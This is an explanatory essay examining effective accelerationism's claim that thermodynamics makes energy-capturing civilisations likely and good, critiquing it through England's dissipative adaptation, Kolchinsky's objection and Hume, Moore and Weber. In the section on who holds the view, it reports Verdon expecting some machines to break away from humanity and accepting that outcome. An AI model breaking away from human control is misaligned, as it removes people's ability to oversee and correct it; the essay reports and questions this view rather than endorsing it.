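# Effective accelerationism's thermodynamic view of value and the orthogonality thesis

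## What effective accelerationism claims about physics and progress

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, that took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its founders make the familiar argument that technology brings wealth and longer lives, but they base it on thermodynamics. They hold that physical law makes life, intelligence and growing civilisations more probable, and that people ought to help this process along. Critics often read this as a denial of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). If good goals came naturally with intelligence, there would be less need for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend.

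The physics comes mainly from Guillaume Verdon, who took a doctorate in quantum machine learning, worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that designs physics-based hardware for AI. He announced the movement in May 2022 under the name "Beff Jezos". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the replies as a mix of positive, critical and perplexed. The movement's name is partly a joke about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI among the gravest risks. "We decided to troll them a bit," Verdon said in a March 2023 conversation, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

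Verdon, signing as beff, wrote the manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with a co-founder who goes by bayeslord. It came out in July 2022 and opens by describing its contents as "quickly put together point-form notes", so readers can't expect a derivation from it. Forbes disclosed Verdon's identity in December 2023. He has since restated the view under his own name, at greatest length in two podcast interviews, in December 2023 and July 2026.

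### Entropy, free energy and a kitchen freezer

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are consistent with what an observer can tell from outside. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. Entropy can fall in one part of the system if it rises at least as much elsewhere. A freezer, for example, lowers the entropy of the food inside it by releasing heat that raises the entropy of the kitchen.

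Freezing a kilogram of water means removing 334 kilojoules of heat from it at 273 kelvin. That lowers its entropy by 334,000 ÷ 273, or about 1,220 joules per kelvin. Suppose the freezer uses 150 kilojoules of electricity. It then releases both the heat and the electrical energy, 484 kilojoules in total, into a kitchen at 293 kelvin, which raises the kitchen's entropy by about 1,650 joules per kelvin. Although the ice is more orderly than the water was, total entropy has risen by about 430 joules per kelvin.

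The electricity in this example is free energy, which *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2025), defines as energy available to do work. For a system at fixed temperature and volume, free energy is F = E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. After the motor has run, all 150 kilojoules still exist as slight warmth in the kitchen air, but nobody can use them to run a motor. This conversion of usable energy into heat is called dissipation.

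Like the freezer, a living cell takes in free energy, as food or sunlight, gives off heat and waste, and stays orderly for as long as the supply lasts. Erwin Schrödinger made this point in 1944. The chemist Ilya Prigogine later added, as *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) recounts, that open systems can organise themselves spontaneously when energy flows through them. A recent paper named after Schrödinger's book, *What is Life?* (2026), proposes six principles for adaptive biological systems, including longevity, fast response and efficiency, and ties each to continual free-energy consumption. E/acc and its critics both accept all of this. But e/acc's argument depends on something close to the claim that nature prefers whatever dissipates the most energy, which is much stronger than the claim that living things must dissipate energy.

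### The argument in six steps

The *Notes* run through their claims quickly and mix them with policy. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Matter that an outside energy source keeps driving tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy. This is a claim in physics, which Verdon takes from Jeremy England's proposal of "dissipative adaptation".
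2. Copying multiplies the things that capture energy, so evolution by natural selection is a special case of the same tendency. Here physics passes into biology.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. An animal that spots a pattern can find food within its own lifetime, where selection needs generations. This is biology, with a speculation attached: that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale.
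4. Firms, states and markets are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources and adapt as organisms do, which makes capitalism itself a form of intelligence. This is economics, and most of it is analogy.
5. The whole process therefore makes larger and smarter civilisations more probable, whether their minds run on cells or on silicon. This is a forecast.
6. People should speed the process up and not slow it down. This is a judgement of value. The manifesto's phrase for it is following the "will of the universe".

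The founders use the word "favours" throughout, but its meaning changes. At first it means that one physical history is more probable than another. Applied to firms, it means winning a competition, and by the end the founders use it to recommend what people should do.

The best support for the claim about intelligence comes from Lloyd's paper. Lloyd considers organisms that harvest free energy using an implicit model of their surroundings. If the real probabilities of events are p and the model's are q, the free energy that an organism loses through its errors is proportional to the relative entropy, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero only when the model is right. For example, if food is on the left nine times in ten, an organism that treats both sides as equally likely loses 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 in these units, on average. If growth depends on the free energy that an organism turns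 into reproductive work, lineages with better models eventually outnumber the others.

There is therefore a reasonable argument linking thermodynamics to something like intelligence, but the quantity that increases in this argument is the free energy turned into *work*. An organism with a better model wastes less of a given supply of free energy, so it produces less entropy at that stage. It may use the surplus to find more food and end up dissipating more in total, but that is a further claim about its behavior.

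The manifesto extends its argument to markets with a theorem from genetics, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the manifesto's paraphrase, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version has each type i make up a share pᵢ of a population and grow at rate wᵢ, with average w̄. The share of type i then changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), so the average changes at Σ wᵢpᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), which is the variance of w. If half of a population grows at 4 percent a year and half at 2 percent, the average is 3 percent and starts to rise by 0.01 of a percentage point a year. If everyone grows at 3 percent, the variance is zero and the average stays the same.

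Verdon and bayeslord conclude from this that regulation slows adaptation by making firms and technologies more alike. They also argue that a central authority sees only part of a chaotic system and models it crudely, so its interventions tend to go wrong. This second argument is an old one in economics and does not depend on thermodynamics.

In the 2026 interview, Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, suggested to Verdon that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as possible if the risk of a disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive innovation comes from the same tails of the distribution as disasters. He may be right, but Fisher's theorem does not show this. The derivation above assumes a population that continues to exist while the shares of its types change, and it has no term for an event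 that ends the whole population. Verdon's view on control has also changed slightly. He told Hsu's colleagues that he used to want pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is right, though for now he would still have no regulation of AI.

Others have made the same forecast without joining the movement's disputes. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes that systems take whichever path dissipates free energy fastest, and that this "forces" civilisations to use ever more power. It suggests that the idea might yield observable predictions but does not test it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) goes further, calling growth one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and concluding that halting AI would be a mistake. Yet it also recommends advanced AI because it could radically reduce civilisation's waste heat, which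 is hard to reconcile with treating dissipation as an imperative.

### Three versions of the goal

Verdon has given different answers at different times about what a civilisation should have more of. The manifesto gives one answer, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* another, and the Manifold interview a third.

| Date and source | What grows | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022, the *Notes* | Free energy captured and converted, to entropy in the premise and to "utility" in the goal | None given |
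| December 2023, Lex Fridman Podcast | Production of entropy, as heat | Comparison with a rock of similar mass |
| July 2026, Manifold | Persistence, and the capture of free energy that sustains it | The Kardashev scale |

The manifesto's premise from physics is about converting free energy to *entropy*, but its statement of aims is about converting it to *utility*, a word the manifesto never defines. If utility means whatever helps a system maintain itself and grow, it is close to Lloyd's useful work, and entropy is what remains after that work is done.

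In the Fridman interview, Verdon emphasized entropy. He said humans are "far more efficient at producing heat" than a rock of similar mass, and so life is a better way for the universe to produce entropy. He is right about the rock. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or roughly 1.4 watts per kilogram, while a rock at the temperature of its surroundings gives off no net heat. But a kilogram of dry wood that burns up in an hour gives off around 4,000 watts, nearly three thousand times as much per kilogram as a person, until the wood runs out. Verdon had just described life as "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy", so his answer is presumably that life looks for more fuel, and that what matters is how long the burning can go on.

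That may be why Verdon put persistence first in 2026, when he told Hsu that he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation. He said that capturing free energy is both the means to this and an objective measure of progress. He offers it as a replacement for hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the good consists of pleasure minus suffering. He considers pleasure and pain only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. He also described free energy as "energy minus entropy", which is harmless as spoken shorthand but leaves out the temperature, by which entropy must be multiplied before it can be subtracted from energy.

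The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964, ranking civilisations by the power they use. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II as one that uses the whole output of its star (about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun), and Type III as one that uses the output of its galaxy. Kardashev put humanity's use at 4 × 10¹² watts, so a Type II civilisation would use nearly a hundred trillion times as much. The paper points out that the scale gives equal rank to a civilisation that wastes its power and one that uses it for sophisticated computation.

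This is awkward for Verdon in particular. Near the end of the Manifold interview, he introduces another measure, the total intelligence of civilisation, and calls more of it "the ultimate good". He calculates it by multiplying civilisation's power use by its intelligence per watt. His company works on increasing intelligence per watt, where he speaks of a ten-thousandfold gain. Such a gain would not move humanity up the Kardashev scale unless people also used more power.

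Verdon says that he is preparing peer-reviewed papers with people from the school of Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the "free-energy principle". None appears to have come out by early December 2026. The papers would need to connect two different quantities called free energy. Friston's principle says that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings acts to *minimise* variational free energy, a statistical upper bound on how surprising its sensory inputs are. Verdon wants civilisation to *maximise* its intake of thermodynamic free energy. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) warns against conflating the two. Verdon claims that they are correlated, because a creature that predicts its world well will also feed itself well. That is plausible for many animals, but it would still need to be shown for civilisations. Friston's principle is itself contested. Maxwell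 Ramstead, in the abstract for University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), calls it "quite polarizing" and says that in some respects it has yet to live up to the hype.

### Who believes this

Many people who use the label have no view on thermodynamics. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, and many others use it to express little more than optimism about technology and dislike of regulation. The cosmic language comes from the movement's founders. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Verdon boasting to the AI laboratories that "we're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

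Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI and a critic of the movement, wrote in December 2023 that Verdon supports a course he expects to end in human extinction, and is content with that. Mowshowitz estimated that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with the label in their Twitter profiles support this position. The estimate is uncertain because he attributes it to surveys without giving their size or wording, and because people who display the label on Twitter are an unrepresentative sample of those who sympathise with it. Verdon's statements in 2026 are milder than Mowshowitz's account. He told Hsu that he hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" between humans and machines, and that AI may help people live longer and become cleverer. He also expects some machines to break away from humanity altogether, and says he is at peace with that.

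## What Jeremy England's physics does and does not show

Jeremy England developed dissipative adaptation while he was a physicist at MIT. He argues that driven matter *can* tend towards arrangements whose history involved absorbing and dissipating a lot of work, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the manifesto by beff and bayeslord. The mathematics behind this is sound, and e/acc's most detailed critic on the physics accepts it, so the dispute is about how much it predicts.

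### From one path to two outcomes

England starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Take a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T, and follow one exact path that it might take, such as the motion of every atom as a billiard ball rolls to a stop. A film of that path run backwards also obeys Newton's laws. Crooks compared the two probabilities:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

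Q is the heat that the path releases into the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. kT is the natural unit for the energy of random thermal motion, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Q/T is the entropy that the surroundings gain, so the relation ties irreversibility to entropy. A molecular event that releases 20 kT of heat is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as its exact reverse. The billiard ball releases perhaps half a joule, or about 10²⁰ kT, and nobody has seen a stopped ball start rolling again by itself. The relation also holds when an outside force drives the system, as long as the force also runs backwards in the reversed film.

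Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this to compare two outcomes, here A and B, that a driven system could reach from the same start. With the symbols slightly simplified, their result is:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = −Δ ln⟨p / p_eq⟩ + ln [R(A) / R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P(A) is the probability of reaching A within a set time, and R(A) is the probability of returning from A to the start in the same time. Each Δ means A's value minus B's. If the right-hand side is positive, A is more likely than B.

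The first term compares the spread of microscopic arrangements inside each outcome, p, with the spread at thermal equilibrium, p_eq. It favours the outcome that is closer to equilibrium. The second term favours the outcome that is easier to reverse. A low barrier between two states speeds up movement in both directions, so a state that is easy to leave is usually easy to reach.

Ψ is the average work dissipated on the way to the outcome, in units of kT. Dissipated work is the work the drive puts in minus any free energy the system gains, so for the same input of work, reaching an outcome with less free energy dissipates more. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) extends the idea to quantum systems and gives a version for single states in which energy has its own factor, e^(−ΔE/kT). Without a drive and after a long wait, only that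 factor remains, which gives the ordinary rule that low-energy states are more likely.

Φ corrects for variation between paths and is never negative. The exact formula averages e^(−W/kT), where W is the dissipated work, so the paths that dissipate least count most. If half the paths to an outcome dissipate nothing and the other half dissipate 40 kT each, the average is 20 kT, but Ψ − Φ is only 0.7. The equation therefore favours outcomes whose paths dissipate work *reliably*. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014 preprint) states that maximising average dissipation alone is not enough to identify a likely outcome.

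### A worked example

Suppose A and B have equal energies, are equally close to internal equilibrium, and have no variation between paths. Reaching A dissipates 20 kT more than reaching B. If the two return journeys are equally likely, A is favoured by e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸ to 1. If the return from A is instead e³⁰ times less likely than the return from B, the odds for A are e^(20−30), so B is favoured by about 2 × 10⁴ to 1, even though reaching A still dissipates 20 kT more.

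In Crooks's theorem, dissipation fixes the ratio of the forward probability to the backward one, but not either probability separately. Heavy dissipation can mean that the forward process is likely, or only that the reverse is nearly impossible, so we can't predict from dissipation alone which outcome will occur.

England's answer was that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that a large and varied set of them should be equally easy to reach and reverse. Within that set, reliable dissipation determines which arrangements are more likely. This is a reasonable idea, but in 2015 England himself called it a speculative hypothesis that needs testing in particular systems. It is also hard to apply. According to the 2016 paper, finding the return probabilities requires the rates of all the transitions in the system, at which point "we may as well run a fully detailed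 microscopic simulation". Perunov and colleagues reduce this difficulty by counting only typical paths, but their equation still includes the return probabilities.

The derivation also requires that the system exchange heat with a bath at constant temperature and that something outside the system do work on it. A dish of chemicals that someone keeps warm and shakes meets both conditions, and so, roughly, does the Earth, which takes in sunlight and radiates heat to space. The universe as a whole does not, because nothing outside it is known to supply it with free energy. Without that drive, ordinary thermodynamics applies, and the universe uses up the free energy it has. The equation therefore cannot support a claim about the "will of the universe".

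### Past dissipation and present dissipation

Ψ measures what happened on the way to an outcome, whereas Verdon is interested in how much energy a civilisation will go on capturing. Perunov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wine glass that resonates with a sung note, absorbing more and more energy until it shatters into shards that no longer resonate. The shattered glass has a highly dissipative past but a reduced ability to absorb work. England had used the same image in 2015 to warn that dissipation rates need not keep rising. He added that in systems close to equilibrium, the process ends in the steady state that produces the least entropy, as Prigogine had found decades earlier.

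The equation is also difficult to apply to a civilisation's power use because, in a steady state, Ψ and Φ are equal and cancel. Heat from cyclic processes, however much there is, therefore adds nothing to the likelihood of the state. This term would give a society that used a constant ten thousand terawatts no advantage over one that used a constant ten.

The theory does work in some simple cases. In one of the paper's examples, a particle can hop left or right over barriers of equal height. An oscillating drive lowers the left barrier and the energy of the left-hand state together, while returning stays equally hard from both sides. The particle then tends to go left, and each leftward hop releases heat. According to the paper, the idea that probability always flows towards more dissipation has intuitive appeal but is "too simple to be true in general".

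*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) describes a simulation in which a toy mixture of reacting particles was shaken at a fixed frequency. Structures emerged that resonated at that frequency, and the extra work they absorbed stabilised them. Perunov and colleagues also point to an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to match its frequency. These results support the claim that a drive can shape the matter it acts on, but each involves one steady drive and one small system.

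The example closest to e/acc's use of the theory is a competition between two replicators, where type B divides faster than type A. Among outcomes that are equally hard to reverse, the most likely are those where B has taken over, and these have also produced the most entropy. This connection between natural selection and entropy depends on the model's assumption that both types are equally likely to undergo the reverse of copying, in which two individuals merge into one. If A's copying were far harder to reverse, each birth of an A would produce far more entropy, but B would still take over at the same pace, because growth depends only on how fast each type divides when reversals are rare enough to ignore.

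### Kolchinsky on self-replication

England's earlier paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012, journal publication 2013), made a more specific claim about living things. If a replicator copies itself at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ, each copying must produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ), in units of k. Readers usually took this as a universal law linking heat to growth and decay. Kolchinsky's *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that no such law can exist.

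The trouble lies in the definition of decay. England's derivation needs the replicator to turn back into the exact materials it came from. Consider a molecule X that copies itself from a raw material A. There are two ways to make X, by copying or by spontaneous formation, and each has its reverse, which Kolchinsky labels "uncopying" for the first and which is simple decay for the second. All routes start and end with the same substances, so thermodynamics requires:

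copying / uncopying = spontaneous formation / simple decay

If copying is a million times faster than spontaneous formation, as it must be for a true replicator, then uncopying, the reverse of copying, is a million times faster than simple decay. Uncopying requires two copies to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the population. Such a replicator therefore cannot have the fixed decay rate per individual that the bound assumes.

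Real organisms avoid this by decaying into something else, as a dead bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen. Growth and decay are then separate processes, so the heat released by one puts no universal limit on the other. England had assumed that turning back into raw materials is always slower than decaying into waste. Kolchinsky shows that this assumption can fail for RNA. Breakdown by water takes about four years per link, while the reversal of copying can take as little as a minute in the right solution.

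For the bacterium *E. coli*, the bound holds but is almost uninformative. England estimated that one division produces entropy of about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k. At the observed death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the minimum set by the bound is 7.6 k, which is less than a cell produces by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its standard fuel.

Kolchinsky works within the same theoretical framework as England. The objection removes the one result that seemed to tie dissipation to the growth of living things in general. It does not affect the 2016 comparison of outcomes, because the replicators there already reverse by merging in pairs. *Hierarchical Autocatalytic Systems as a Bridge between Maximum Entropy Production and Bayesian Posterior Contraction* (2026) describes the objection as contradicting "some strong readings" of England's bound, and *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022)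 had already described dissipative adaptation as "still somewhat controversial".

### A tree, two planets and a black hole

The most thorough reply to e/acc's use of this physics is *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post goes through the 2016 derivation, finds only a typing error, and then examines whether the theory can predict where life will appear.

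In a simple thought experiment, a tree stands on dark soil, cut off from everything except light and heat. Its leaves turn some sunlight into sugar and the rest into heat, and the tree later burns the sugar, so nearly all the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the same light would warm the soil. Dissipation is about equal in both cases, so it can't explain why there is a tree. One reader objected that trees may absorb more light than bare ground, and over pale sand they surely do. But then whether a tree increases dissipation depends on the colour of the soil, so it isn't a law of nature that trees do.

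The same argument applies to a planet. Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, but its radius is only 0.38 of the Earth's. Multiplying by 0.38² gives between 0.7 and 1.5 times the Earth's total. Mercury therefore dissipates about as much solar energy as the Earth, although it has no life. The comparison is slightly inexact because Mercury radiates from a hotter surface and so produces less entropy per joule. A lifeless Earth would be a better control, and it too would absorb sunlight and radiate it away as heat. The planets differ in their chemistry and temperature, which enter the equation through its other terms.

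Life hardly appears in estimates of the universe's entropy. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) puts the entropy of the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, nearly all of it in supermassive black holes. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us, has an entropy of about 2.6 × 10¹²² k. Egan's thesis, *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), ranks smaller black holes after supermassive ones, then light and neutrinos, with the gas between stars far below.

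Black holes dominate because their entropy grows with the square of their mass, as *Biocosmology* (2022) explains. A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ k. By England's estimate, turning a kilogram of nutrients into 10¹⁵ bacteria would produce about 3 × 10²⁶ k of entropy. Dropping the same kilogram into a black hole of three solar masses would produce about 3 × 10⁴⁷ k, a billion trillion times as much.

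In a comment under the post, its author imagines a civilisation that uses the entire output of the Milky Way and releases it as heat at the temperature of deep space. To protect an inhabited system, the civilisation stops two black holes of three solar masses each from merging. The author estimates that this prevents as much entropy as the civilisation would produce in over 3 trillion years. That looks too high. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so the merger would double the total, from 9 + 9 = 18 to 36 in squared solar masses, if one ignores the energy lost as gravitational waves. The increase is about 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k, or 2.6 × 10⁵⁵ joules per kelvin. A galaxy's output of roughly 10³⁷ watts, released at 2.7 kelvin, produces about 3.7 × 10³⁶ joules per kelvin each second, so it would take about 2 × 10¹¹ years to produce the same amount. This is less than a tenth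 of the author's figure but still more than ten times the age of the universe. The author's conclusion therefore still holds, since preventing this one merger would leave the civilisation a net reducer of entropy for longer than stars like the Sun last.

This counts most against Verdon's 2023 statement, which measured life's success by the entropy it produces, and less against his later emphasis on persistence and captured free energy. A defender could also say that orbits and pressure keep matter from falling into black holes. That is true, but it means that barriers can matter more than the amount of entropy that could be produced, and barriers may also keep a lifeless planet from giving rise to a civilisation.

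### What a local version would save

The best reply to these objections drops the claim about the universe and defends only the claim about small chemical systems. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, argues that structures are favoured where they give access to free energy that would otherwise stay unavailable. Fuel that a high chemical barrier keeps from reacting is a better example than sunlight on soil, which turns into heat whatever grows there. The LessWrong post itself concedes that nuclear reactors have split uranium that nothing else would have split.

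Ueltzhöffer adds an argument about intelligence. Structures far down the chain from the original energy source feed on leftovers, so they have little energy to spare. The work a system wastes, in units of kT, is at least the amount of information it stores about its surroundings that doesn't help predict them. A system with little energy to spare therefore has to predict well or fall apart. This fits Lloyd's result that organisms with better models waste less free energy, and it explains how a process that dissipates energy overall could favour efficient parts.

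*A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) makes a conditional claim of this kind. It holds that physics overwhelmingly favours evolving replicators "once critical thresholds are surpassed". It proposes testing this by feeding RNA building blocks into a reactor seeded with random sequences and measuring the heat output. A plot of the logarithm of heat output against time is a straight line under ordinary exponential growth, but should curve upwards if evolving replicators take over. The paper reports no such experiment, but a positive result would be evidence for the local version.

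If the local version is right, much of the first three steps of e/acc's argument holds. Some driven matter becomes tuned to its energy source, sometimes through replication, and scarce energy can favor systems that predict. Each of these claims holds only for some systems under some drives, and researchers have to find out which.

England's physics gives much less support to the forecast that larger and smarter civilisations are the probable outcome. That forecast would require the return probabilities and barriers for a whole planet of people and machines, which nobody can calculate. High dissipation and irreversibility also do not distinguish growth from ruin. A forest fire releases in a few days energy that the forest stored over decades, and the ash does not turn back into trees. A war that destroyed an industrial civilisation would also dissipate a great deal of energy and be very hard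 to reverse. England's equation applies to both growth and destruction, and it cannot show which is more likely without the return probabilities and barriers.

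## Whether what nature favours is therefore good

Suppose the physics held after all, and thermodynamics really did make energy-hungry civilisations the likeliest outcome. E/acc would still need a reason to call that outcome good. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the movement's core thesis is that "that process is good and we should keep it going". On Manifold in 2026 he described e/acc as a framework that works out from physics what is good and moral. The argument has three premises:

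1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy.
2. What the universe favours in this sense is the objective measure of progress.
3. People ought to promote progress.

These premises imply that people ought to promote the capture of free energy. Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise if "progress" means change for the better. The second is the problem, because it treats a fact about probability as a standard of value.

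### Hume's gap and Moore's question

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move without explanation from what is the case to what ought to be. Facts alone do not entail a duty. "This pill will stop your headache" gives you no reason to take the pill without a further premise, such as that the headache is bad for you or that you want it gone. E/acc's second premise is of this kind, so the argument is not simply a logical error. But physics cannot supply that premise, because England's equation has terms for probability, work and heat, and none for better or worse.

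In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer for treating more evolved conduct as better conduct. If "good" meant "more evolved", Moore argued, nobody could sensibly ask whether more evolved conduct is good, just as nobody can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Yet people do ask, and they understand each other when they disagree. They can also ask whether capturing more free energy makes a civilisation better. Moore added that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive, which leaves open whether the survivors are good.

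Moore's test has a well-known weakness. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. A defender of e/acc could likewise say that goodness has turned out to be free-energy capture, even if the two terms differ in meaning. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, since this explains why an electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen. A defender of e/acc would similarly need to show that free-energy capture accounts for the moral judgements that people are surest of.

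The thermodynamic view of value does badly on some easy moral cases. A reader commenting under the manifesto by beff and bayeslord imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe" and the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. A defender can fairly reply that the manifesto recommends the growth of life and civilisation and does not endorse whatever happens. But a tumour is also driven matter that captures free energy and copies itself, often taking up sugar much faster than the tissue around it. The defender can add that the tumour dies with its host, so the living patient captures more energy in the long run. The case for treating her then depends on what she will go on to contribute, and it becomes very weak if she is ninety and retired, although most people think the doctor should still treat her.

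*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives another example, nature's "penchant for infant death". For most of history, something like half of all children died before adulthood. Today about 4 percent die before the age of five. Societies with a lot of energy to use largely brought this about, as a follower of Verdon could point out. But that is a reason to value energy because it keeps children alive, whereas the second premise counts the children's survival as progress because of the energy.

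Some sympathisers seem to hold the value before the physics is established. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* agrees that "we should align with the will of the universe", but expects that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

### Ostwald's energetic imperative

Before Verdon, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, also drew a morality from the second law. He reasoned that free energy that dissipates unused cannot be recovered. He therefore proposed an "energetic imperative" to use energy and not waste it, as a rival to Kant's categorical imperative. Ostwald judged cultures by their *Güteverhältnis*, in effect their efficiency at turning raw energy into useful forms. A steam engine that converts 15 of every 100 joules in its coal into motion scores 0.15, and one that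 converts 30 is twice as good by this measure.

Max Weber, a founder of sociology, reviewed Ostwald's book with open scorn that same year. Jon Mark Mikkelsen, who co-translated the review as Weber's *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984), notes that Weber repeatedly argues that the existence of a condition in a society does not mean it should exist. Weber also attacked what he called *Produktivismus*, roughly the belief that any technology that makes industry more productive must be good for society.

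Ostwald's term for efficiency, *Güteverhältnis*, helped to hide the gap between being efficient and being good. *Güte* can mean goodness of heart or generosity, and Mikkelsen accuses Ostwald of using it to turn a description into praise, when German already had a neutral technical word for efficiency. An arms factory and a hospital laundry could have the same *Güteverhältnis*. The manifesto's terms "utility" and "fitness" also make it easy to mistake description for praise.

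Stewart argues in *Sociology, Culture and Energy* that Weber's dismissal led sociologists to ignore Ostwald's contribution to their understanding of energy. Stewart may well be right, but Weber's objection to the imperative would still stand even if energy explained a great deal about how societies develop.

Ostwald and Verdon both start from the second law of thermodynamics but reach nearly opposite advice. Ostwald wanted people to dissipate as little energy as possible for a given result. Verdon, in 2023, praised life for producing more heat than a rock does, though his later interest in intelligence per watt brings him closer to Ostwald. Both positions are compatible with the second law, but Ostwald's preference for thrift and Verdon's preference for growth came from outside thermodynamics.

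### If the trend is inevitable

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* argues that if people can choose whether to go along with nature's preference, it can't be a very strong one. In the paper's comparison, someone who falls out of an aeroplane has no such choice about obeying gravity. This puts e/acc in a dilemma, because the trend towards greater civilisations needs no advocates if nobody can stop it, and if people can stop it, physics has not settled what will happen, let alone what should happen.

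Verdon has taken both sides on whether the trend he describes is inevitable. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his claim was "just a statistical statement about the future" and that "we're not on stiff rails". A moment later he compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people may disbelieve but have no option to disobey. On Manifold he called progress inevitable, but then described a future in which a world government stops it by taking control of AI, and an asteroid eventually wipes out a civilisation that never learned to deflect one.

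Marxists had the same argument in the 1890s. A critic asked why they would found a party to bring about a revolution they considered inevitable, when nobody founds a party to bring about a lunar eclipse. Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian Marxist, answered that human action helps cause a revolution, unlike an eclipse. Verdon can give the same answer. A predictable trend may still depend on people's efforts, and if it does, campaigning for it is not pointless. But a forecast that many others will join the campaign does not help a person decide whether joining is right.

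His reply uses the idea of hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true. He says people steer the world towards the future they expect, as a car goes where the driver looks. He thinks those who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely, because research into dangers explores designs close to the dangerous ones. He also says people who feared human-level AI described it so vividly that company leaders set out to build it. There is some evidence for this, as one of his interviewers recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given some credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about AI.

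But warnings can also prevent the outcomes they describe. Engineers made flying safe largely by thinking about how aircraft fail. Verdon himself warns of a tyranny with a monopoly on AI, which he shouldn't do if thinking about an outcome reliably makes it more likely. When asked to describe this tyranny, he did say at first that he would almost rather not, in case it gave anyone ideas. Hyperstition also falls on the second side of the dilemma, because if beliefs steer the future, people have a choice of futures and need some standard other than probability for choosing among them.

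Verdon's other reply is "accelerate or die". Hsu described a world split between a region that slows AI down and one that develops it without restraint, and they agreed that the second would make the first irrelevant. This has some force as practical advice. Most people want their families, cultures and ideas to last, and if falling behind would destroy those things, they have a reason to keep up. But that reason depends on what they already want, and it no longer applies if acceleration would not preserve those things. Verdon concedes this risk when he says that a lineage that stays the same becomes unfit, while one that changes very quickly loses its resemblance to what it started as.

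The two regions could also agree to slow down together. Hsu and Verdon object that this would require a world government, and that so much power would attract people who abuse it. This objection is serious, but it is a political one that appeals to the badness of oppression and doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

### The case against pleasure

Verdon's argument for measuring progress in energy begins with a criticism of hedonic utilitarianism, which he takes to be popular among effective altruists, though he doesn't know whether all of them hold it. He regards pleasure and pain only as signals, a "biased and noisy estimator" of expected persistence, and would rather maximise persistence itself. On this account, the end of a love affair hurts because it lowers the chance of passing on one's genes or ideas.

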